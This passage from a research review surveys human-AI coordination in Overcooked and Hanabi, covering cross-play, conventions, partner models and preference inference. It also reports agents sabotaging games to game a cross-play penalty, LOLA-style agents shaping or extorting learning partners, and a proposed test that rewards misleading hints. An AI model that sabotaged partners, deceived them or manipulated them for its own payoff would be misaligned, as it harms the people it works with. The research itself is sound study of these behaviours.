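Here $J$ is the average reward of a pair of players, and $\pi^*$ is the earlier convention that works best with the new one. The first term rewards success in self-play, and the second penalises success in cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

These two terms alone encourage sabotage. Sarkar and colleagues describe a cook that leaves a plate in an odd place and watches whether its partner picks it up. If the partner doesn't, the cook infers that the partner follows another convention and ruins the game to keep the cross-play reward low. Both players get the same points for soup, but the training objective penalises success with such a partner, so the cook uses its partner model against its partner.

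The third term prevents this with "mixed-play". A game begins with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves and then switches to self-play without notice, so an agent that sabotages the game risks lowering its own reward. In a simpler game on a balance beam, agents trained without mixed-play stepped off the beam in 16% of cross-play games, while agents trained with it never did.

The final agent learned to do well in self-play while imitating all the conventions. With 25 people in Coordination Ring, it scored an average of 3.68, compared with 2.08 for a self-play agent and 3.25 for people playing with a human expert. One user wrote that it seemed to see into the future. The agent does not use the history of play to adapt to a person, which Sarkar and colleagues leave to future work, but it responded to the current situation well enough to give people the impression that it was adapting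 to them.

People's conventions varied less than the method allows for. Of the 25 participants, 20 most often followed the convention that ordinary self-play had found.

### Training across many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity*, Jha and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 by training a single agent in self-play on a large range of computer-generated kitchens. They found that the agent worked well with people, although it had only played with itself. This approach assumes almost nothing about the human partner.

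It does not remove conventions altogether. In a foraging game, two players score only if they meet at one of two goals. With unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar goal positions, an agent trained this way scored about half as much as one trained by Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* introduces.

CECP varies the partners and the kitchens together. Six agents first train in self-play across generated kitchens, and the researchers save early, middle and late versions of each. A new agent then trains with these partners, also in generated kitchens, to maximise

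$$J = \mathbb{E}[\text{soup reward}] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat p(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big]$$

The hidden state $z_t$ summarises the game so far, $a_t$ is the agent's own action, and $s_{t+1}$ is the next state of the kitchen. The next state depends partly on the partner's move, so the prediction loss encourages the agent to represent what its partner will do. Without this loss, the agent did worse in cross-play.

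In the human study, 73 people each played one game of 200 steps with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agents were CECP, fictitious co-play, CoMeDi, MEP (which encourages variety among simulated partners), PACE (which rewards an agent for identifying its partner) and the self-play agent trained across many kitchens. CECP scored highest, although it and the many-kitchens agent were the only two that had not trained on the kitchen used in the game. After each game, people rated how far they agreed that the agent had adapted to them, got in their way or been frustrating. They rated CECP the most adaptive, the least obstructive and the least frustrating.

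The researchers also trained linear probes to predict from CECP's hidden state whether its partner was an early, middle or late version. The probes did better than chance and improved as the game went on. When the researchers applied the same probes to games with people, the people they classed as "late" reported the most Overcooked experience on average, though the relationship was weak.

CECP's behaviour also depends on its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent is holding an onion, the nearest pot contains one onion, and another pot contains two. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearest pot, since its partner will probably bring the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walks to the other pot and completes that soup itself. The kitchen looks the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what happened earlier in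 the game. This behaviour is therefore stronger evidence than the probes alone that the agent uses a partner model. However, the agent mainly represents skill, and the researchers note that it doesn't capture a partner's finer intentions.

### Switching between specialists

An agent that trains with many partners may learn a single policy that works tolerably well with all of them but adapts to none. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, from February 2026, instead sorts simulated partners into groups by how well they play with one another's teammates, and trains one specialist for each group on the reward for soups.

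Each group has its own ToMnet-style network for predicting the partner's high-level actions, such as delivering a dish, and a general network learns from all the groups together. During a game, the agent finds the group whose network's predictions most closely match the general network's, and hands control to that group's specialist.

With ten unfamiliar artificial partners, this agent matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the players could see only part of the kitchen. The researchers did not test it with people. When they replaced the 44 high-level actions with the six basic ones, such as moving left, the average score was only slightly lower. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from recognising which kind of partner is playing, and less from describing its behaviour in terms of intentions.

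### A partner who wants tomato soup

The partners in fictitious co-play differ in skill and convention, but all learned to serve as many soups as possible, while people may have other preferences. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024) argues that the conventions of self-play agents, such as using only one particular counter, rarely appear in human play, and instead uses scripted partners with favourite recipes.

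*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows what can go wrong when an agent has never trained with a partner who has preferences. In its Distant Tomato kitchen, a soup of three onions or three tomatoes earns 20 points, and a mixed soup earns nothing. The tomatoes are far away, so cooking onion soup is the better way to get a high score. Under fictitious co-play, all the simulated partners in this kitchen learned to cook only onions, and so did the agent trained with them. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, this agent adds an onion and spoils it, and both lose the same number of points.

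The remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives each simulated partner a reward function of its own:

$$R_w = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k$$

Each $\phi_k$ records an event, such as putting an onion in a pot, and $w_k$ is the number of points the partner gets for it. The researchers chose the weights at random from short lists. A partner with a weight of −10 for putting onions in pots and 20 for picking up tomatoes will avoid onions and fetch tomatoes. For each kitchen, they trained 36 such partners, kept the 18 that differed most, and added 18 ordinary ones. An agent with a memory then trained with the resulting 36 partners.

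Yu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward would lead a partner to play that way. A "preference" in this method can therefore represent a habit or a lack of skill as well as a wish.

These are the results in Distant Tomato:

| Partner and measure | Fictitious co-play | HSP |
|---|---|---|
| Script that only puts tomatoes in pots: score | 15.6 | 277.9 |
| Script that divides its time between adding tomatoes and delivering: score | 177.9 | 234.6 |
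| People who preferred onions: score | 343.7 | 340.3 |
| People: wrong ingredients the agent added to part-filled tomato pots | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| People: tomatoes the agent added to part-filled tomato pots | 0 | 1.41 |

With the first script, HSP's score amounts to about 14 soups a game, while fictitious co-play averaged less than one. The human figures come from 60 volunteers, 12 in each of five kitchens, who first played freely and ranked four agents, then played for the highest score they could get. In Distant Tomato, they generally agreed that HSP was the best partner, but its average score with them was slightly lower than fictitious co-play's (332 and 306 from the two starting positions, against 351 and 321). With so few people and such variable scores, this difference means little. Since onions are the better choice for points, the second stage also gave people a reason to set aside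 any liking for tomatoes.

HSP did less well in a later comparison. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to imitate the best responses to partners with hidden preferences, given the record of up to five previous games with the current partner. In Coordination Ring, 36 people played eight games in a row with each of four agents. CooT averaged 63.5 points and HSP 40.5, the lowest of the four. CooT also received the highest rating for adaptivity, 3.1 compared with 2.2 for HSP, and half the participants chose it as the best agent. HSP's ranking in this kitchen was also weaker in the original study, where people placed MEP above it.

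These studies differ in agent speed, length of play and training, so their scores can't be compared directly. Each team also found that its own new method performed best. *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) did too, and it reports a strong correlation between an agent's average score and how much people preferred it. People may therefore prefer an agent largely because they score well with it, so a high rating doesn't show that the agent considered what they wanted.

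### The reward behind the help

In the definition Yu and colleagues give, the partner maximises its hidden reward $R_w$, which only the partner can see. The assisting agent maximises the game's reward, $R_t$:

$$\pi_A = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{R_w}\big[J(\pi, \pi_w \mid R_t)\big]$$

The hidden reward determines how the partner $\pi_w$ behaves, but the agent is evaluated only on $R_t$, so the partner's preference for tomatoes matters only through its effect on the score. Once a pot contains two tomatoes, adding a third makes a soup worth 20 points and adding an onion makes one worth nothing, so an agent that maximizes only points should add the tomato.

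The training reward in Distant Tomato also included bonuses. The agent received 10 points for picking up a tomato when its partner wasn't holding one and a pot contained only tomatoes, and 5 for adding a tomato without spoiling the soup. It lost 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. In the other kitchens, such bonuses faded to zero during training, but here they faded only to half their original size. Yu and colleagues appear to have used the same bonuses for the methods they compared with HSP. The simulated partners in those methods would rarely have started a tomato soup.

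These bonuses depend on what is in the pot and in the partner's hands. A partner who added a tomato by accident would trigger them as readily as one who preferred tomatoes, so the bonuses do not make the partner's preference part of the agent's objective. However, they make it unclear whether the agent would have learned to help with tomato soup from the soup reward alone.

The results also leave open whether the agent represents the preference. It can see the pot, and a rule such as "add whatever is already in there" would produce the correct placements without any memory of the partner. A better test would be to give the agent an empty pot after its partner has made several tomato soups. An agent that had inferred the preference might fetch a tomato, but the 15-point penalty trained this agent not to put the first tomato in.

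### When honouring the preference costs soups

Suppose there is time left for either ten onion soups or eight tomato soups, and the partner would rather make tomato soup but will help with either. An agent that maximises the game's reward will cook onion soup, for 200 points rather than 160, however well it knows what its partner wants. Now suppose an onion soup is worth 10 to the partner and a tomato soup 30, and the agent adds the partner's payoff, weighted by $w$, to the game's reward. The onion soups are then worth $200 + 100w$ to the agent and the tomato soups $160 + 240w$, so it cooks tomato soup if $w$ is greater than about 0.29.

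The result changes if the partner refuses to touch onions. Working alone, the agent might finish only five onion soups, worth 100 points, so it scores more by helping the partner make eight tomato soups. An agent that gives its partner's wishes no weight can therefore end up making tomato soup with a partner that refuses onions, even though it would make onion soup with one that prefers tomatoes but is willing to use onions. The scripted partners in Distant Tomato never switched to onions, so helping them with tomatoes was a good way to score.

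To separate the two motives, researchers would need a partner that shows a clear preference but cooperates either way, in a kitchen where satisfying the preference lowers the score. They would also have to train the agent without bonuses for handling tomatoes. If the agent still gave up points to make tomato soup, that would be evidence of value uptake. Yu and colleagues did not run such a test, and no published Overcooked experiment seems to have done so.

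Designers can make a preference override the score by writing it into the agent's reward, as they do for agents whose objective is the human's reward. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) describes a milder version, in which agents have adjustable weights for delivering dishes, filling pots and plating soup. Every delivery gives all players 1 point, but an agent whose delivery weight is set to "Discourage" loses 1 point whenever it delivers a dish itself. It therefore gains nothing by delivering, but still gains 1 point when its partner does. If the partner neglects a finished soup, the agent has no reason to serve it, so the team can score less when the agent respects the setting. The agent receives this preference as an input and does not have to infer it from how its partner behaves.

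## Hanabi agents and the conventions they learn

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. They depend on hints from their partners, and to use a hint well they have to work out why the partner gave it. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a test for AI because people seem to rely on theory of mind when they play it.

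### Rules and scoring

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their four or five cards facing outwards, so everyone sees every hand but their own.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in one partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and each discard restores one. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives.

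The whole team gets one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. Under the official rules a team that loses its third life scores 0, but some researchers let it keep its points, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. The team has 25 cards to play, and a player needs two hints to learn both the colour and the number of a card. One hint can cover several cards, but there are still too few hints to identify every card fully.

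### One hint, read in two ways

Suppose Ann tells Ben that his second card is red. Nobody has played a red card, and Ben can't see any other red cards. Taken literally, the hint means that this card is red and the rest of his hand is not. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, and only a 1 can start the red stack, so playing the card would succeed with probability 0.3.

But Ann can see the card, and she spent a token on it. If the two of them share a convention that a colour hint marks a card that is ready to play, Ben knows he has a red 1. Without a firm agreement he can still reason about how Ann chooses her hints. Let $q$ be the probability that she gives this hint when the card is a 1, and $r$ the probability that she gives it when it isn't. Then

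$$P(\text{1} \mid \text{hint}) = \frac{0.3\,q}{0.3\,q + 0.7\,r}$$

If Ann is nine times as likely to give the hint when the card is a 1 as when it is not, the probability that it is a 1 rises from 0.3 to 0.79. If she is equally likely to give it either way, the probability stays at 0.3. Ben is using Bayes' rule as in Bayesian theory of mind, except that he uses his model of Ann to learn about his own card instead of her goal.

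The convention is arbitrary. A colour hint could instead mean "keep this card", and a pair who both read it that way could also do well. The pair makes mistakes when Ann means one thing and Ben understands the other.

Experienced players use conventions that require more steps of reasoning. In the finesse, Ann tells a third player, Cal, that he has a 2. The white stack needs a 2, so Cal will probably assume that his card is white and play it. Ben can see that the card is a red 2, which would lose the team a life if played before the red 1. Since Ann wouldn't want that, Ben concludes that he must be holding the red 1, typically as his newest card, and plays it before Cal's turn. Cal's red 2 is then playable, so the team plays two cards for one hint token. Ben has to consider what Ann expects Cal to believe.

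### Private codes from self-play

In self-play, an agent learns to maximise the score it gets with a copy of itself:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$$

Here $J$ is the average score, and $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy $\pi$. This objective does not favour a code that a stranger could understand. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a self-play agent that used hints of one colour to mean "discard your first card", and another, trained separately by the same method, that took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

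Twelve agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi, averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves but only 2.52 when paired with each other (cross-play). Each agent had learned what its hints meant to a copy of itself, and relying on those meanings hurt its play with other partners.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the 1-point levers at random, so two separately trained agents match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would do much better if both chose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one with a different value from the rest.

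Other-Play changes the training objective so that agents find choices like this:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

$\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after one of them. In the lever game, a relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers, so an agent that always picks the same one matches its relabelled partner only one time in nine. In Hanabi, a relabelling shuffles the colours in one of 120 ways. During training, each player sees the cards under its own random shuffle, so a convention such as "blue means discard your first card" stops working because the partner may see blue as green.

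A code that treats all colours alike can survive. One Other-Play agent used any colour hint at all to mean "play your fifth card".

Adding Other-Play to SAD raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, with hardly any change in self-play. Without Other-Play, an extra training task, predicting whether each card was playable or safe to discard, raised the cross-play score to 17.65, probably because it encouraged agents to act on what they knew about the cards. Using both methods raised it to 22.07.

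The researchers then asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players knew Hanabi but were not experts. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These averages include points scored before running out of lives, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. When two people played the same deck with different agents, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of the 20 comparisons and lower in three.

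The self-play agent in this trial had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Cross-play between runs of the same program can therefore be a much easier test than playing with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses a related concern that the results may depend on details of how researchers implement a method.

### Off-belief learning

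Relabelling can't remove every arbitrary convention, since a pair can also build codes on numbers or card positions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, instead control how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. The agent assumes that a fixed base policy $\pi_0$ chose all of them, while the new policy $\pi_1$ will choose all future ones. The value of a position is then

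$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\big[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\big]$$

Here $\tau^i$ is everything player $i$ has seen and done, and $\tau$ is the full history, including the hidden cards. $B_{\pi_0}$ gives the probability of each full history, assuming $\pi_0$ made the past moves. The agent learns to choose the actions with the highest expected value under these beliefs.

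At level 1, the base policy picks actions at random. A random partner is as likely to give Ben the red hint when the card is a 1 as when it isn't, so $q = r$ and the probability stays at 0.3. Level 1 agents therefore interpret hints almost literally. They still learn to give useful hints, because their training assumes that their partner will use the facts well.

Level 2 uses level 1 as its base policy. Since level 1 agents tend to share useful facts, a level 2 agent can infer that a card is more likely to be playable if its partner has pointed it out. Each further level interprets hints as if they came from an agent one level below. In theory, a given base policy leads to only one result, so agents trained separately from it should end up with the same conventions.

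A small game shows why the method treats the past and the future differently. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. They both gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, for a reward of 0.5 points.

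Self-play agents learned to signal with the light. They scored 10 with about half of the other agents and −10 with the rest, which had learned the opposite code. A level 1 Bob learns nothing from the light, so he declines to guess, and the pair scores 0.5. Alice would score 1 by ending the game and 5 by removing the wall (10 for a correct guess minus 5 for the removal). She therefore removes the wall, and every pair of level 1 agents scores 5.

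If Alice instead expected Bob to act at random in future too, removing the wall would lose her about 4.8 points on average, and she would end the game. The first level of k-level reasoning makes this assumption, and each later level is a best response to the one below. K-level reasoning can still work in a richer game such as Hanabi. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) got competitive results by training all the levels at once, along with an agent that learned a best response to all of them.

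Hu and colleagues tested their agents in two-player Hanabi, including with a behavioural clone trained on games from an online platform. A team that lost all its lives scored 0:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
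| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

A pair of level 1 agents can score nearly 21 points with practically no conventions. The later levels add about three points, both in self-play and with the clone. Other-Play agents had settled on number hints to tell a partner to play a card. They averaged 22.81 with another agent that used number hints this way, but 4.05 with one that used colour hints. Level 4 agents favoured colour hints, and averaged 14.46 with the number-hint agent and 21.78 with the colour-hint agent.

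Unusually, off-belief learning represents the partner only through an assumption about how it chooses its actions, and the agent uses that assumption to interpret the partner's hints. One network learns to predict the agent's own hidden cards from the history of play, assuming that the base policy chose the moves. Another learns how much each action adds to the shared score.

### A benchmark of human clones

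Testing agents with people is slow and hard to repeat, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduces standard substitutes for human players. They were built from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the online platform hanab.live. All of these games follow the H-group conventions, a published collection of techniques.

A behavioural clone copies human moves well, but it gets lost in positions it hasn't seen. The two-player clones scored 0 in 11% and 18% of their self-play games. The researchers improved them with further self-play, using the loss

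$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{score}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term rewards a high score, and the second penalises the policy $\pi$ for departing from the clone's choices. The resulting agents, called human proxies, scored 0 in at most 0.1% of two-player games. Their most likely move matched the human's 63% of the time, slightly less often than the original clones' did. Dizdarević and colleagues did not test the proxies with people.

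These are the first two-player results with the proxies:

| Agent | Training | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | Shared score, no human data | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | Shared score, with a clone as partner | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | Shared score, with 144 simulated partners | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | Shared score, with relabelled colours | 13.91 | 19 |
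| Self-play | Shared score, with a copy | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | No Hanabi training | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No Hanabi training | 5.43 | 0 |
| Behavioural clone | Imitation of human moves | 2.12 | 0 |

Agents that used human data had only the 1,858 two-player games that the researchers released. A best response to a clone trained on the full set averaged 22.59, so off-belief learning beat agents that used a small amount of human data but not one that used a large amount. Other-Play's mean was much lower than its median of 19 because many of its games went well while others failed badly. Fictitious co-play, which had worked well with people in Overcooked, did poorly here.

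The researchers also measured how much probability each agent gave to the moves people made in other games. Agents that did better on this measure did not always score higher with the proxies. The behavioural clone did best on it but had the lowest score with the proxies, while the best response to a clone did much worse on it but had the second-highest score.

### The convention gap

A low cross-play score shows that something went wrong between two agents, but not which hint they misunderstood. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a more direct measure. For each card a player plays, they compute the probability $\hat p_i$ that it will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They set $y_i$ to 1 if it does fail and to 0 if it doesn't. Then

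$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

For Ben's red card, $\hat p$ is 0.7. If players in his position hardly ever fail, they must be getting information elsewhere. The paper proves that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, players use only the record of the game, and a partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content.

| Players | Failures predicted from literal content | Actual failures | Gap, in percentage points |
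|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People playing with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | 16.4 |
| Pairs of rule-based AI agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

The first two rows come from different groups of people. The pairs played on hanab.live, where the community teaches conventions, so having an AI partner doesn't fully explain the difference between the rows.

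Two of the AI partners, Full and Intentional, chose hints by reasoning about what the person should do in response. A third, Outer, gave informative hints without such reasoning. Judged by the literal content of the hints, people took similar risks with all three, but the cards they played failed 14.4% of the time with Full, 17.6% with Intentional and 34.4% with Outer. The difference between Outer and the other two also held among people who had played with both kinds of partner. Average scores ranged from 2.9 with Outer to 12.1 with Intentional, counting lost games as 0.

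When people played cards that no hint had pointed to, the cards failed 84.3% of the time with AI partners, compared with 72.2% predicted from the literal content of the hints. With human partners, they failed only 22.3% of the time, compared with a predicted 68.5%. This may be because people read the AI's hints as if it followed conventions it didn't have.

Fukushima and colleagues warn against treating the gap as a direct measure of convention. A partner that prefers to point out playable cards also produces a gap, even if the two players have never agreed on anything. A player who plays a card only when it is certain to succeed has a gap of zero, however much the partner's hints reveal.

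### Where people and agents differ

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, break the gap down by situation. At level 5, about three quarters of it comes from one situation, in which the agent plays a card immediately after a colour hint points to it. Going by the hints' literal content, 41.1% of these plays should fail, but only 0.8% did. The level 5 agents have in effect learned that a colour hint means "play this". People on hanab.live had almost the same gap in this situation.

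The largest difference arose when a hint pointed to one card and the player then played another, as in the finesse. After colour hints, the gap for these plays was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5, and people made them about nine times as often. In the clearest cases, a colour hint pointed to one card and a person immediately played a different card that no hint had ever pointed to. These plays had a predicted failure rate of 69.6% and an actual failure rate of 5.7%. A second collection of games from the same platform showed the same pattern.

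Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express this kind of hint, because the agent at each level interprets past actions as if a fixed base policy had chosen them. Even without this convention, the level 5 agent averages 24.16 points when playing with a copy of itself, compared with an average of 18.52 in the human games.

The researchers also tested whether the agents depended on their main convention by preventing them from playing a card immediately after a colour hint. The average score fell by 2.03 points, and the agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later. When the researchers blocked such cards for as long as the agent knew only their colour, the score fell by 5.77. The agents therefore use the convention to score points, which probing their hidden states could not have shown.

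### Language models

Language models are trained on human text that includes descriptions of games, so they don't have to invent a code from scratch. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged around 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. The specialised agent in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) scores at least 20 with copies of itself in teams of two to four.

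Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points and teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini with a Grok 3 Mini raised the score by about 1.7 points, whereas self-play agents' scores collapse in mixed teams. This result covers only one pairing of models, but it is what one would expect if the two interpret hints in roughly similar ways.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small model by reinforcement learning, using a language model's ratings of each possible move. The small model's Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points, and its success rate in an unrelated group guessing game rose from about 61% to 72%. The training rewarded good moves and had no term for what a partner wanted.

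There is little evidence on how language models play Hanabi with people. DeepSeek-R1 played 100 games with the human proxies in the 2025 benchmark. In two-player games it averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when its prompt described the human conventions, and in both cases it scored 0 in at least half its games. With three players it averaged over 14 and beat all the other agents tested, which did not include off-belief learning.

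Newer models still have trouble agreeing on a code with unfamiliar partners. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested language models on the cat-and-dog game. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, used the light to mean "cat", but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took it to mean "dog". In its written reasoning, each model described its choice as the usual or natural one. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, mostly accepted the penalty for removing the wall.

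Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made them do worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and otherwise turned on the light, whichever animal it saw. Giving all the models the same written principles for coordination led them to consistently remove the wall and earn 5 points. Hayler and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's general ability and its success, even among newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

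### Conventions without preferences

From a Hanabi convention, a player can infer what its partner knows, what the partner intends a hint to achieve, and how the partner will interpret the next one. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) measures abilities of this kind by scoring how well language models infer the reasons behind hints. Conventions carry no information about a partner's preferences, because the rules give every player the same goal. As in any shared-reward game, the best policy is the same whether or not an agent cares about its partner's reward, so Hanabi can't reveal whether it does.

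Human players have preferences about their partners that the score doesn't measure. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Siu and colleagues in which people preferred a rule-based partner to a learned one, although the two scored similarly. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent, as part of a project to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. None of the training objectives described above includes people's answers to such questionnaires.

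### Whether following a norm is a step towards sharing values

An agent that follows a community's norms has arguably taken a first step towards sharing its values. People often come to care about rules they first followed for convenience. An agent that knows what others expect of it also has part of what it needs to respect their wishes.

Hanabi agents learn to act on how a partner will understand them, and the most successful ones can do this with partners they have never met. But a convention, in the sense used by the philosopher David Lewis, whom Fukushima and Puphal cite, lasts because it solves a coordination problem. Each player does best to follow it as long as the others do. A driver who keeps left in Britain and right in France adapts to other drivers without needing to share their values. Similarly, an agent that reads colour hints as "play this" because doing so scores points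 is modelling its partner instrumentally, even though the partner benefits equally.

The human proxies' training loss penalises departures from human play even when a departure would raise the score. If the trained network's objective came to match that loss, the proxy would give up points to play as people do. But the loss is based on what people did, not what they wanted, so if the players on hanab.live grew tired of their conventions and adopted others, the proxy would still have an incentive to follow the old ones.

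Testing for value uptake would require changing the game, because under the normal rules a misleading hint hurts the agent as much as its partner. Researchers could offer an agent a private bonus that it can earn only by misleading its partner. Honest hints could at first be habit, but if the agent still gave them after long further training in which deception earned more reward, that would be better evidence that its partner's interests had become part of its objective. None of these Hanabi studies ran such a test.

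## Agents that use a model of a person to influence that person

Most of the agents described so far treat their partner's policy as fixed and learn a best response to it. But people adapt to whoever they play with. An agent that can predict how its partner will adapt can choose its actions partly to steer the partner towards the policy that suits the agent best.

### Opponent shaping

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA for playing with someone who is still learning. An ordinary, or "naive", learner adjusts its policy parameters $\theta^1$ to raise its value $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$, as if the opponent's parameters $\theta^2$ would stay the same. A LOLA agent maximises the value it will have after the opponent's next learning step:

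$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+\Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

Here $V^2$ is the opponent's own value and $\eta$ is the size of its learning step. That step depends on $\theta^1$, because the way the agent plays affects what pays for the opponent. Differentiating through the step adds a second term to the agent's usual update:

$$\Delta\theta^1 \;\propto\; \nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 \;+\; \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

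The new term multiplies how much a change in the opponent's policy would help the agent by how far the agent can redirect the opponent's learning.

Unlike an agent with a fixed partner, a LOLA agent needs the partner's payoff, $V^2$, because this determines what the partner will learn. The agent still maximises only its own payoff, $V^1$, so it uses $V^2$ only to predict and influence the partner.

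The main test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. If the agent always cooperates, its opponent learns to defect, getting 0 a round instead of −1. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, an opponent that always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, so it learns to cooperate.

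Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 a round. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06. In a separate test, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, which averaged −1.99, and the LOLA agent gained more.

These LOLA agents could read their opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tested a grid game in which a player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is the other player's colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. A more accurate partner model made LOLA agents more cooperative. They took their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate those parameters from moves.

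### Extortion

Cooperation emerged because two LOLA agents were shaping each other. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because each assumes it can shape its opponent without having to adapt in return. When only one player shapes the other, the outcome can be unequal.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) explains how extortion works in the prisoner's dilemma. The extortioner ties the two players' rewards together so that it gains more than its opponent from any cooperation, but the opponent still does best by cooperating. With the payoffs above, an extortioner could hold its gain over mutual defection at three times its opponent's. An opponent that always cooperates then averages about −1.57 and the extortioner −0.71. Since −1.57 is better than the −2 from constant defection, an opponent that follows its own reward learns to cooperate despite earning less than the extortioner.

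Agents discover such strategies by themselves. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents trained against naive learners extorted them into unfair cooperation, much like the agents that Weis and colleagues trained against a frozen opponent. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) found extortion-like play with all three shaping methods it tested. One of these methods, Shaper, also won an average of 0.9 points a round from an opponent that was still learning in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which players who choose at random break even.

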